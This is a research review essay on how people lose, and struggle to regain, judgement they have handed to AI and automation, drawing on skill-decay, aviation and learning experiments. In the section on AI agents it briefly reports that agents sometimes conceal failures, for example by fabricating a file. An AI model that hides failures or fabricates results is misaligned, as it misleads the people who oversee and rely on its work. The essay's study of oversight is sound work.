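# Failed reintegration: when human judgement handed to AI cannot be recovered

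## What it takes to return a delegated judgement to people

People and organisations increasingly let AI systems do work that once depended on human judgement, and sometimes they need to take that work back. In 2015 a Finnish IT services company withdrew software that had for years handled the depreciation of fixed assets such as buildings and machinery. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) found that the company's accountants then skipped a required step for two years, because the software had always done it and they hadn't known it was necessary. That software was far simpler than current AI systems, but many health-care workers now worry about losing skills to AI. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a US survey in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians feared this would happen through over-reliance.

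*Delegation* means letting an AI system do a perception, evaluation or memory task that a person used to do or would otherwise do. A *displaced judgement* is a human judgement that nobody exercises any more because the system does the work instead. *Reintegration* means returning a delegated task to people at a stated standard of performance. A *failed reintegration* is an attempted or needed return that does not reach that standard within the time and cost the situation allows.

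Whether returning a judgement to people counts as a failure depends on the standard used and the period considered. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), a fuller study of the same firm, describes skills that were clearly rising again by mid-2017. Clients and the tax agency had queried balance sheets in the meantime, so the return failed by the standard of that work, but over two years it was on its way to succeeding.

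"Failed reintegration" is a description, not a settled term. Most researchers write about deskilling, skill decay, dependence or overreliance, and new terms keep appearing. *AI Debris* (2026) uses "capability debris" for the loss of human judgement and expertise that outlasts an AI system, and warns that organisations often expect the old capability to return by itself once the system is gone. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) describes a person's difficulty with "re-entry" into a function they had given up.

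People need to be able to take back a delegated judgement only where somebody may one day have to do the work. Drivers of automatic cars, for example, have lost little by forgetting how to change gear. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) proposes the standard of "governable dependence", under which people keep the abilities their role still demands, for instance because they must supervise a system, contest its output or answer for the result.

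### What people hand over, and who loses it

Perception means picking something out, as when an endoscopist spots a polyp during a colonoscopy. Evaluation means judging something against criteria, as a caseworker does when deciding whether a benefits claim meets the conditions. Memory is what a person retains and can recall, such as a route across town or the steps for shutting down a machine.

People discover errors at very different speeds in these functions. A driver who has forgotten the way finds out within a few junctions. A missed polyp leaves no sign on the screen that anyone missed it, so the colonoscopy studies compare detection rates over many procedures. A wrongly refused claim looks just like a rightly refused one until the claimant appeals. Many jobs also combine these functions. The accountants had stopped both keeping up with tax rules (memory) and checking whether the finished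 reports were right (evaluation).

Handing over a function is also different from doing it faster. Someone who uses a tool to type up a judgement they have already made has not delegated that judgement. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of how young adults see their own dependence on AI, participants separated efficiency from delegation. By delegation they meant giving up the thinking itself, including learning and decision-making, and they felt that this left gaps in their abilities, though the study did not test those abilities.

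The loss can fall on a person, an organisation or a society, and a loss at one level need not spread to the next. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It argues that it always matters who is in control and at what level, and that people can lose control of a lower-level matter while keeping it over a more important one. Similarly, an employee may forget a procedure that a colleague still knows. The firm loses the function when nobody on the staff can do it, as nearly happened in Finland when the designated expert resigned soon after the software was removed. Even then, a firm can hire someone or buy help from outside.

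A society cannot buy a lost skill from outside itself. It loses a function when the profession has stopped producing people who can perform it, or when nobody wants the function back. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* calls the second condition "preference inversion" and sets a strict test for it. The person must prefer to go on delegating, be unable to perform the function unaided at the required level, and discount or deny the loss. This is a theoretical prediction, and whether any whole population meets the test is an open question. But it suggests that the people affected by a loss at this level may report no problem.

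### Four requirements for a return

For a function to come back to people, four things have to be in place together:

- Someone notices the need for a return.
- Someone has the ability to do the work, or can relearn it soon enough.
- There is an independent standard, meaning a way of checking whether a judgement is right that does not rely on the AI being judged.
- Someone has the authority and the time to act.

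Chin and colleagues describe control as a loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, and much of this list would fit into it. But the loop can obscure one item, the need for an independent standard, because a person may sense, decide and act smoothly on a wrong idea of the right answer.

Faults and loss of skill are hardest to notice when a system works well or seems to. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes automatic controllers in industrial plants that correct for a developing fault and so keep the readings steady. The operators see no trend until the process is beyond control. Loss of skill can also go unnoticed because the automated system keeps working, which Rinta-Kahila and colleagues call *latent deskilling*. The accountants' missing step is an example of this.

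When the need to return a judgement to people is clear but staff can no longer do the work, managers may promise to retrain them. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, use simple arithmetic to show why that promise cannot replace spare capability. If new training takes four periods to have any effect and staff lose 10% of their capability in each period, an organisation that needs a capability of 1 throughout must start with 1.372, which three rounds of loss reduce to 1 (1.372 × 0.9³ ≈ 1). An organisation that starts with exactly 1 falls short after the first period, however good its training programme. These rates are illustrative, and a real organisation would have to measure its own.

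People who take back a judgement also need a standard for checking their decisions, which is easier to overlook than time or skill. A benefits office might switch off an eligibility model and ask its caseworkers to decide claims again. Even if they have the time and most of them remember the job, they can learn little beyond agreeing with the model if the only examples of "correct" decisions in the files came from it. They need evidence from outside the model, such as appeal outcomes or a sample of claims that investigators have worked through from scratch.

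A lack of either authority or time can prevent people from taking back a delegated judgement. Bainbridge mentions an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. Those operators evidently thought they could run it but lacked permission. Time is the harder constraint in a fast process. Where a failure can unfold within seconds, as in a pressurised-water nuclear reactor, Bainbridge advises relying on an automatic response, and not building the plant if no reliable one exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

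People can also keep formal authority over a system after that authority has stopped being much use. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes organisations that keep the legal right and physical access to switch a system off but have no workable alternative to it. It argues that what matters is whether delegation "remains reversible in practice". Governments often write formal authority into policy. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites Green's 2022 survey of 41 government policies that require human oversight of algorithms. Green concluded that people largely cannot provide the oversight required, and that the policies can lend legitimacy to flawed systems.

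### Deskilling and never-skilling

When an AI system becomes unavailable, a person who has lost a skill may at first look much like one who never had it. *Deskilling* is losing a skill through lack of use, and *never-skilling* is failing to acquire it because the AI did the work from the start. Both occurred in one team at the Finnish firm, where one accountant had handled fixed assets before the software arrived and had forgotten how, while another had taken on the task afterwards and had never learned.

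Strictly, only deskilling is a recovery problem. A deskilled person has an earlier level of skill to return to and may benefit from *savings*, the time or practice saved when relearning something compared with learning it for the first time. A never-skilled person has no savings and needs ordinary training, which takes the usual time and depends on finding somebody who still knows the work well enough to teach it. An organisation may be trying to recover a function it once had through employees who never performed it. Those employees are learning the work for the first time, so a plan that allows only for refresher courses will be far too short.

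*AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for medical trainees and adds another category, mis-skilling, in which a learner acquires a flawed competence that seems sound. It cites an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which medical students saw misleading AI-generated explanations. The students' diagnoses were less accurate than at a baseline without explanations, and their confidence no longer corresponded to whether they were right. Mis-skilled people are a particular hazard when a judgement is returned to humans, because they would volunteer to take it over.

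Telling these cases apart requires measuring *unassisted performance*, how well people do a task without the AI. Gan and Gan point out that a single measurement taken while the tool is present cannot show whether its users are also learning. Unassisted performance can separate deskilling from never-skilling only if someone also tested the same people before the AI arrived, or at least knows what they could do then.

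### Bainbridge's argument

The usual starting point for this subject is still Bainbridge's five-page paper, which deals mainly with the process industries and takes some examples from aircraft cockpits. It begins with a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable and so automates as much of the process as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. In practice, this means checking that the automatic system is working and taking over, or calling someone who can, when it is not.

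Taking over requires manual skill, which fades when operators only monitor. Bainbridge notes that when an experienced operator moves a process to a new level, they make few adjustments and the output changes smoothly, while an inexperienced operator overshoots and the output swings back and forth. An expert who has spent years monitoring may have become an inexperienced operator again. They also have trouble interpreting the plant's response, because a strange reading could come from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. Operators usually take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than on a normal day.

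Knowledge of the process also fades without use. People retrieve knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they build working knowledge by trying things and seeing the results, so classroom teaching without practical exercises does not replace it. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of the time, monitored by former manual operators, were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. In present terms, the former manual operators risked deskilling, while their successors risked never-skilling, which means not acquiring the skills at all.

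Operators also need a shorter-lived kind of knowledge, a picture of what the process is doing now. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this picture. Someone who must step in at once, however skilled, has to act on minimal information.

Watching an automated system is also hard. Vigilance studies had shown that even motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms can replace this watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Asking operators to keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge's deeper objection is that the operator has been given "an impossible task". If the computer is there because human judgement was not good enough, the operator has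 no way to know whose decision to accept when the two disagree.

The paper says the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, even though they rarely need anyone to step in. It suggests that operators run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift or, if that isn't possible, train on simulators. Since no simulator can reproduce an unknown fault, it recommends teaching operators general strategies instead of set responses.

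Bainbridge reasons from a modest body of research, and later findings are mixed. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, reviewing studies of office work in their earlier paper, cite one in which company-wide planning software caused no deskilling, and another in which workers' growing knowledge of the system made up for what they lost about the task. In aviation, according to Gan and Gan, simulator evidence suggests that pilots who rely on automation keep their manual control better than the cognitive skills needed to fly by hand, so the two kinds of skill that Bainbridge discusses do not fade equally. Bainbridge's argument still holds because it is limited to cases where people stop practising a task but remain responsible for it when the machine fails. In those cases, knowledge of the software cannot make up for lost knowledge of the task, because the software is unavailable.

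### From control rooms to AI agents

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a large language model, that uses tools such as a code editor or a web browser to carry out a task in many steps, and that may ask its user to approve certain actions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to these systems and sum it up as "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user is in some ways worse off than the plant operator, because the user has to supervise while trying to get their own work done, and plans, reasoning and intermediate results arrive faster than anyone can review them. After enough requests for approval, people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

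The independent standard for checking the work is also weaker. A long text or a program often has no single correct version to compare it with, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers took an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Failures are also harder to notice because agents sometimes conceal them, for example by fabricating a file. Mitchell and colleagues raise a further possible danger that Bainbridge's plants did not have. Developers may use approvals as a training signal, and if tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training can favour outputs that get less scrutiny. The paper does not show this feedback loop happening in a deployed system.

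Mitchell and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that people using a search engine judge the results it returns, whereas people using an agent authorise its actions and so must follow a plan as it unfolds. This shows that the two tasks differ, but it does not show that people will fail to adapt, and some of their evidence comes from self-reports and an early brain-recording study of essay writing. Another objection is that better-aligned systems will make oversight unnecessary. They answer that nobody has yet demonstrated the advances this assumes. Bainbridge's final irony suggests a further answer, which is that if failures become rarer without disappearing, the people on call get even less practice for the ones that remain.

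Keeping people involved in the work does not by itself preserve their ability to take a judgement back. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), which catalogues the risks of AI agents at work, found that full automation mostly exposes the organisation to financial losses or operational failures. When an agent assists a worker instead, the worker risks a slow and largely invisible loss of skill. According to the paper, agents that suggest next steps and flag priorities unasked speed up this loss, because workers hand over more of their judgement without deciding to.

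Gan and Gan reach a similar result from economics without assuming that anyone is careless. While an automated checker works, each improvement to it reduces what extra human skill adds, so an organisation that weighs costs sensibly will pay for less practice. In their numerical illustration, the organisation with the best checker catches 99.3% of errors while the checker runs and 21.5% when it first fails, compared with 86.8% and 75.0% for the organisation with the weakest checker. These figures come from a model with chosen parameters, but an organisation could test Bainbridge's closing point on itself by measuring the same two rates.

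Some industries already require regular practice. Gan and Gan cite US rules under which a reactor operator keeps active status only by working at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in each calendar quarter, and an airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type within the past 90 days. Mitchell and colleagues want people who supervise AI agents to do the underlying task regularly without the AI, and to be tested with planted errors to check whether they still catch them. The EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Gan and Gan note that it does not specify how those people are to stay competent once AI does the routine work.

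## Forgetting and relearning after long disuse

Rules that require pilots and reactor operators to practise regularly depend on an estimate of how fast an unused skill fades. Psychologists have been making such estimates since the 1880s, and some of their studies have followed people for longer than any study of AI users has. Most of this research measures how badly people perform on their first attempt after a break, and much less measures how much practice they then need to regain their old standard. An organisation taking a judgement back from AI has to know both.

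### Savings

Hermann Ebbinghaus, a German psychologist who experimented on himself, found a way to measure relearning. He read rows of thirteen nonsense syllables aloud at a fixed pace until he could recite them from memory. He then waited for between 20 minutes and 31 days and learned the same rows again to the same standard. He expressed savings as the share of the original effort that he did not have to repeat. *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure* writes it as

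Q(t) = (L − Lₜ) / L

where L is the time or number of repetitions needed to learn something the first time, and Lₜ is the amount needed to relearn it after an interval t. Someone who needs 20 trials at first and 8 trials later has saved 12 out of 20, or 60%. Savings of zero mean that relearning took as long as learning, and savings of 100% mean that the person had forgotten nothing.

Savings can reveal learning that an ordinary test misses. After a month away, a person may be unable to recite a single row of a list, and so score the same as a newcomer, yet still relearn the list in fewer trials.

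Ebbinghaus's savings on relearning fell from about 58% after 20 minutes to 34% after a day and 21% after 31 days, so most of the loss came early. Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve*, found a similar curve when Dros spent 70 hours learning and relearning lists over the same intervals. Dros worked through 33 practice lists beforehand so that general improvement at learning lists would not be mistaken for memory of a particular list. Both experiments tested one person on syllables chosen for their lack of meaning. Using meaningless syllables makes the measurement cleaner, but the percentages are a poor guide to how much an accountant or a doctor would forget.

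The idea of savings is more useful here than the numbers. Savings are a proportion of the original learning time, but an organisation has a fixed number of days or months for a return. A person with savings of 60% on a skill that took two years to learn still needs almost ten months to recover it. If the organisation has one month, the return fails. A procedure that takes an afternoon to learn is easy to recover even with no savings.

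### How far performance falls

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998), a meta-analysis, is the standard reference on how well people perform on their first attempt after a break. It pools 178 results from studies that trained adults in a task, left them without practice and then tested them again. It expresses each loss as an effect size, the change in the average score divided by the spread of scores (the standard deviation). An effect size of −1 means the average person has dropped to a level that about 84% of people exceeded straight after training.

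| Time without practice | Average change (standard deviations) | Number of results |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 0.02 | 3 |
| 1 to 7 days | −1.01 | 89 |
| 8 to 14 days | −1.52 | 13 |
| 15 to 28 days | −0.93 | 19 |
| 29 to 90 days | −0.65 | 33 |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.39 | 7 |
| 181 to 365 days | −1.03 | 11 |
| More than 365 days | −1.27 | 3 |

People often cite the figure in this paper's abstract, a loss of 1.4 standard deviations after a year, but the paper's table gives 1.27, based on only three results. The losses in the table also don't grow steadily with time. Those after two weeks are larger than those after a year, probably because each row pools different studies of different tasks. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a later meta-analysis limited to workplace-relevant research, found a smaller average loss of 0.38 and no clear linear relationship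 with the length of disuse.

A much larger review, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), did find a trend after pooling 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports on skills that involve physical movement. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations for each month of disuse, and speed fell by 0.06. People lost half their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half their gains in speed after about 13 months.

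*A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023), the dissertation behind that review, projects these rates forward. It predicts accuracy losses of 1.18 standard deviations after one year and 2.12 after two. The two-year figure needs caution because only 14 of the 493 intervals in the main analysis were longer than a year, and more than a quarter were two days or less. The length of disuse also explained only about 14% of the differences between studies in how much accuracy people lost. A manager who knows only that an employee last did a task 18 months ago therefore has little basis for predicting how well they will do it now.

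The type of task also matters. Arthur and colleagues found an average loss of 1.15 for cognitive tasks and 0.75 for physical ones. They define cognitive tasks as those that involve perceptual input, mental operations, problem solving and decision making, which is close to what people now delegate to AI. The average loss was 1.00 in studies that scored accuracy and 0.32 in those that scored speed. These averages combine all lengths of disuse, so they don't show whether performance declined faster on one type of task than another.

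The 2025 review left out purely mental skills, so it cannot settle the matter for judgement. But Tatel also applied Arthur and colleagues' method to studies of physical skills published up to 1998. In the first week, accuracy fell by only 0.13, compared with the 1.01 that Arthur and colleagues found across all kinds of task. This fits the idea that the mental part of a skill fades first, though the two analyses also used different sets of studies.

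Tatel reports that people kept their accuracy better on real-world tasks than on laboratory ones, but the real-world tasks were also more complex, so it is unclear whether realism or complexity made the difference. Accuracy also declined 0.06 standard deviations a month more slowly when people had occasional chances to perform the task, even if only in an earlier test. That is a large benefit from very little practice, given that the average loss was 0.08 a month.

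### How long retraining takes

Researchers who study skill decay usually try to keep relearning out of their results. Tatel describes a golfer who misses the first putt by two feet and then puts all the others within six inches of the hole. Averaging all the putts would hide how much the golfer had forgotten, so Tatel used only the first trial or block of trials wherever a study reported it. An employer planning to return work to people would also want to see later attempts, since they show how quickly the skill comes back, but in an emergency the first attempt may be the only one.

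Tatel cites a study by de Ruijter and colleagues in which only 5% of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after certification. Relying on the others at short notice would be unsafe. But the pass rate does not show whether they had narrowly missed the standard or forgotten nearly everything, so we can't know whether they needed an hour's refresher or the whole course again.

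Evidence on retraining is thin and mixed. Tatel also cites work by Henik and colleagues on military tasks such as operating a tank's gun or missile launcher, where simple refresher exercises often failed to restore the procedural knowledge that soldiers had lost. But Boet and colleagues reported in 2011 that people retained complex medical procedures for at least a year after a single session in a realistic simulator. These results don't give a general rule for how long retraining takes, so an organisation would have to time some of its own staff as they retrain.

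It would also have to decide what counts as back to standard, because people can trade speed for accuracy. Some of the studies in Tatel's review found that people were more accurate after a break but slower, or faster but less accurate. A caseworker who decides every claim correctly at half the old pace has recovered the judgement, but the benefits office may still be unable to clear its queue.

### Pilots who seldom fly by hand

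Airline pilots are a closer match for people who supervise AI, because they keep working and watch while automation does much of the flying. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) begins with a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying and tested them four months later. The pilots' "hand-eye" skills of scanning instruments and moving the controls had held up surprisingly well, but their ability to recall procedures, keep track of completed steps and picture the aircraft's position had deteriorated significantly. US rules reflect this difference. Pilots who have not flown for almost two years can still fly in visual conditions without passengers, but they lose the right to fly on instruments after six months.

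Casner and colleagues tested whether automation had the same effect on pilots who were still flying. They put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, with an average of 17,844 flying hours, in a simulator for about five hours and switched off different parts of the automation. A co-pilot working with the researchers carried out instructions but gave no advice. All 16 pilots had trained thoroughly in flying by hand and navigating by radio beacon. Only two ever practised flying without the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows which control movements to make), and none practised beacon navigation without the flight computer's course to refer to.

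The pilots handled the aircraft mostly well. When they flew the arrival by hand without the flight director, they strayed from their course in one of 48 assignments. They controlled speed less well, and did worst under partial automation. When they abandoned a landing and climbed away, they missed 12 of 32 speed targets with the flight director and automatic throttle on, compared with 2 of 32 without the flight director. This suggests that a partly automated task can be harder than a manual one.

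The mental work went much worse. Without the flight computer, seven of the 16 pilots misjudged the point at which to abandon the approach, six flew the wrong heading afterwards and three descended below the permitted minimum. Four failed to start a descent to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart. Only one pilot completed the exercise without any such error. Nearly all of them remembered how to use the equipment and could still tune and reach a beacon, but they had trouble working out where they were and what had to happen next.

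The researchers also made instruments fail without the usual warnings. All 16 pilots noticed when an altimeter went wrong, but five never checked it against the others, and 12 followed the faulty reading until they were more than 300 feet off their altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 of the 16 flew close enough to a stall to set off the warning. Half of them set it off at least four times, and one did so 13 times. Pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling readings did no better, perhaps because their training covered only a few familiar failures.

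This looks like deskilling, but the experiment cannot prove it, because nobody had tested these pilots earlier and there was no comparison group. Some may never have been good at diagnosing failures, and three of the 16 did not agree that they had received considerable training in it. In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) nevertheless fit a mathematical model to the results by treating a 38% failure rate as a 38% loss of capability, which assumes that almost all the pilots could once do the task.

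### Why hand control lasts longer than keeping track

Casner and colleagues suggest that the pilots had once practised instrument scanning and aircraft control until they no longer had to think about them. Keeping track of a flight is different because pilots have to do it afresh each time. "You have to build that picture, rely on it, and update it," Casner told the news service Inside Science. Bainbridge's plant operators built the same kind of picture when they came in before their shift to see what the process was doing.

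The two kinds of skill also get different amounts of practice. Eleven of the 16 pilots at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off, so they still got some practice at flying by hand. The flight computer calculates the route, follows it and moves on to each new stage automatically, so a pilot can stop following along. Airlines expect pilots to check its work, which could in principle maintain their navigation skills. About every two minutes, the researchers asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more from the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues take this as a sign that pilots who habitually stop following the automation lose the ability to do without it. That is plausible, but the study tested only 16 pilots on a single day, and it could equally be that distracted people make more mistakes.

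Evidence is weak for the older theory, held by many researchers, that skill at continuous tasks such as steering lasts longer than skill at tasks with fixed steps such as checklists. Arthur and colleagues found the opposite, and Tatel found no consistent pattern. Tatel points out that real jobs such as surgery combine both kinds of task.

Fine enough measurements do show hand control eroding, though. In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues compared 27 long-haul captains, who had made an average of 3.4 landings in the previous 30 days, with 30 short-haul first officers, who had made 16.6. Each had to land by hand after the autopilot failed. Seven of the captains (25.9%) and two of the first officers (6.7%) exceeded the limits pilots must stay within to keep their licence. The captains did worse despite having over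 four times as many flying hours, but they were also 20 years older on average and were flying a much heavier type of aircraft.

A larger experiment, *Flying the Needles* (2016), separated some of these factors by testing 126 randomly selected airline pilots in four groups: captains and first officers, each from short-haul and long-haul fleets. Long-haul pilots flew less precisely, and fleet type predicted performance better than any other factor. Recent practice mattered significantly more than total experience or years since flight school. Casner and colleagues had found no significant link between recent practice and handling errors, but they tested far fewer pilots and counted only large deviations. Together, the studies suggest that experienced pilots who seldom fly by hand become less precise long before they become unable to do it.

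### Advice on manual flying, and Air France 447

In January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration warned airlines in a safety alert that continuous use of automatic flight systems does not reinforce manual skills and could weaken a pilot's ability to recover quickly when an aircraft gets into trouble. It encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand in training and on ordinary flights when the workload is low, but set no minimum number of hours. Casner and colleagues' results suggest that this recommendation addresses only part of the problem, because a pilot who flies by hand while the computer handles the navigation gets no practice at keeping track of the flight.

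People who warn about lost flying skills often mention Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Haslbeck and colleagues, for example, call it a prominent disaster that points to a lack of manual flying skill. According to the French investigators' final report, published in 2012, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot at the controls then raised the nose until the aircraft stalled, and the crew never recognised the stall. The investigators attributed this partly to the absence of any training in manual handling at high altitude, or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed at that height.

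The crash is strong evidence that a sudden return of control to people can fail. It is weaker evidence of skill loss, because the missing training suggests that the pilots had never learned the skills they needed (never-skilling). The remedy also differs from that for skill loss, because flying by hand more often at low altitude would not have taught them how the aircraft behaves near its ceiling.

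### Finding the way and looking things up

People relied on satellite navigation for a memory task long before they relied on chatbots. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) tested 50 regular drivers in virtual environments and found that those who had used satellite navigation more over their lives were worse at finding their way without it. When they retested 13 of the drivers three years later, spatial memory had declined more steeply in those who had used satellite navigation most in the meantime. The heavier users had not initially believed they had a poor sense of direction, which makes it less likely that a weak memory had led them to rely on the device.

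Park and colleagues quote the correlation from the follow-up as −0.68, but 13 people are too few for a firm estimate, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.9 to −0.2. They also translate the correlation into a decline of roughly 30%, but it shows only that heavier users tended to decline more, not how much anyone lost. The study did not require the drivers to give up the device, so it does not show whether their spatial memory would have come back.

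Relying on a computer to store facts may make people less likely to remember them in the first place. Sparrow, Liu and Wegner (2011) asked people to type trivia statements into a computer. Those who thought the computer would erase the statements remembered more of them than those who thought it would save them. Attempts to replicate the paper have had mixed results. A large project by Camerer and colleagues (2018) failed to reproduce another of the paper's experiments, in which difficult questions seemed to make people think of computers. Schooler and Storm (2021) reproduced the effect of saving, but only when participants had already seen that the computer saved things reliably.

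If the effect is real, it is closer to never-skilling than to forgetting, because people who expect to look something up may never memorise it. Office staff who have always asked an AI system for the rules on a case could similarly have never learned those rules, even after handling thousands of cases.

### What carries over to AI

People usually relearn a skill faster than newcomers learn it, and there is no obvious reason why this should change when an AI system has taken over the work. An organisation that still employs people who did the job before the AI took over therefore has an advantage. This advantage may be larger than the meta-analyses suggest, because 88% of Arthur and colleagues' data came from laboratory studies, whereas an experienced professional may have practised for decades. Earlier reviews had rated continued practice after first mastering a skill as the most important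 protection against forgetting. Arthur and colleagues found that it had only a small effect, but just 30 of their results included any information on it.

The people in these studies could also check their performance against a standard, which an organisation may lack. Ebbinghaus could check every row against a written list. The pilots had charts that showed the correct heading, and examiners who knew what a good approach looked like. Caseworkers who take back benefit claims from an AI may have no independent standard. If so, even those with high savings in relearning will struggle to tell whether their old judgement has come back.

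In most decay studies, people also stop practising entirely, while someone who uses AI at work usually still reads, corrects or approves its output. Whether this maintains a skill probably depends on how people do it. An assessor who decides each claim before looking at the system's answer is still practising, but one who only reads and approves the answer is in much the same position as a pilot who has stopped following the route.

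## Experiments that take the AI away

Experiments can directly test whether people who have worked with AI can still do the work without it. Researchers randomly assign people to do the same task either with an AI system or alone, then take the AI away and give everyone the same test. Random assignment should roughly even out differences in ability and motivation between the groups, so the AI is the most likely cause of any clear gap in scores.

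Such a gap does not prove that anyone has got worse. People who work alone often improve during the session because they are practising, so someone who used the AI can end up behind them without having lost any skill.

### Asking for answers

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three of these experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the first, people worked through 15 fraction problems, and one group could use a chatbot for the first 12. The researchers had given the chatbot each problem and its solution in advance, so anyone who typed "answer?" immediately got the correct answer. They removed the chatbot without warning before the last three problems. The chatbot group solved 57% of those, compared with 74% for the group that had worked alone throughout.

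Part of that difference may have come from a flaw in the analysis, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to remove people who could not do fractions, but such people could pass by copying the chatbot's answers. This check and a separate attention check removed 43 of the 163 people working alone and only 6 of the 191 with the chatbot, so the chatbot group probably kept more of its weakest members.

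The second experiment avoided this by starting everyone on three easy problems without help and judging their ability only by those. It also gave the people working alone a panel of worked solutions that vanished when the chatbot did, so both groups saw the same change on screen. The chatbot group solved 71% of the problems and the other group 77%, so the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, found a larger gap after only five questions with AI help. The chatbot group answered 76% of the final questions correctly and the other group 89%.

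The harm in the second experiment was concentrated among people who asked the chatbot for answers. They made up 61% of the chatbot group and solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, almost the same share as the people who worked alone.

People chose for themselves how to use the chatbot, so these figures don't prove that direct answers were the cause. The 37 who reported not using it had worked through the problems unaided, just like the control group, yet they solved 89% of the final ones against the control group's 77%. The chatbot can hardly have caused that difference, so they were probably better at fractions, or keener, from the start. Likewise, some of those who asked for answers may have been weaker or less keen to begin with, although the groups' scores on the three opening problems did not differ significantly.

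Better evidence comes from experiments that assigned the type of help at random. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which nearly 1,000 high school students practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, a tutor designed to give hints instead of solutions, or no AI. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the students came from about fifty classrooms at one Turkish school and had four 90-minute sessions. The ordinary chatbot raised practice grades by 48%, but when it was taken away, its users scored 17% lower than students who had practised without AI. The hint-giving tutor raised practice grades by 127% and largely removed the later harm.

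A 12-week experiment with chess-club members varied the help even more narrowly. Everyone trained on an app that warned them when a position contained a particularly good move and gave feedback after they had played. According to *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, a description of the platform, the only difference was that one group also had a button that revealed the best move. Players with the button improved by 30% and players without it by 64%, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, an article by one of the researchers. Players with the button asked for help about five times a game in the first week and 11 times a game by the last. They also played 24% fewer training games, so they missed practice both by asking for moves and by playing less.

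Both groups in the chess experiment had AI, so the result gives no reason to think that the players would have done better without it, though it is often taken as a warning about AI in general. Glessmer (2026) notes in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, a blog post about the research paper, that players in both groups learned more than club members who had stayed out of the study. That comparison is weaker than the one between the two groups, because players who sign up for three months of training may be more dedicated than those who don't.

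### Programmers learning a new tool

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested people who had not yet learned the skill. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. In a quiz straight afterwards, without AI, the assisted half scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15% of the marks, although the paper gives 17%. A summary by Anthropic, the AI company where the research took place, gives averages of 50% for the assisted half and 67% for the unassisted half, but its chart shows about 65% for the unassisted half.

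The largest gap was on questions about debugging (finding and explaining errors in code). Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned to debug. The assistant did not save its users a significant amount of time on average, because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it.

Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings to see how people had used the assistant. Four programmers who had it write all the code finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%, about the same as the programmers without AI. Four who kept asking it to check or repair their code did worst, taking 31 minutes and scoring 24%. These groups are tiny, and again people had chosen their own approach, but the pattern matches the one Liu and colleagues found.

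Participants in any online experiment of this kind could use AI when told not to. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the group without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did so after stricter warnings. For the main study, the researchers switched to another recruitment platform and checked the recordings. When researchers only ask people not to use AI, as Liu and colleagues did, some of the "unassisted" scores may come from people who used it.

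### Trials in which AI users did as well or better

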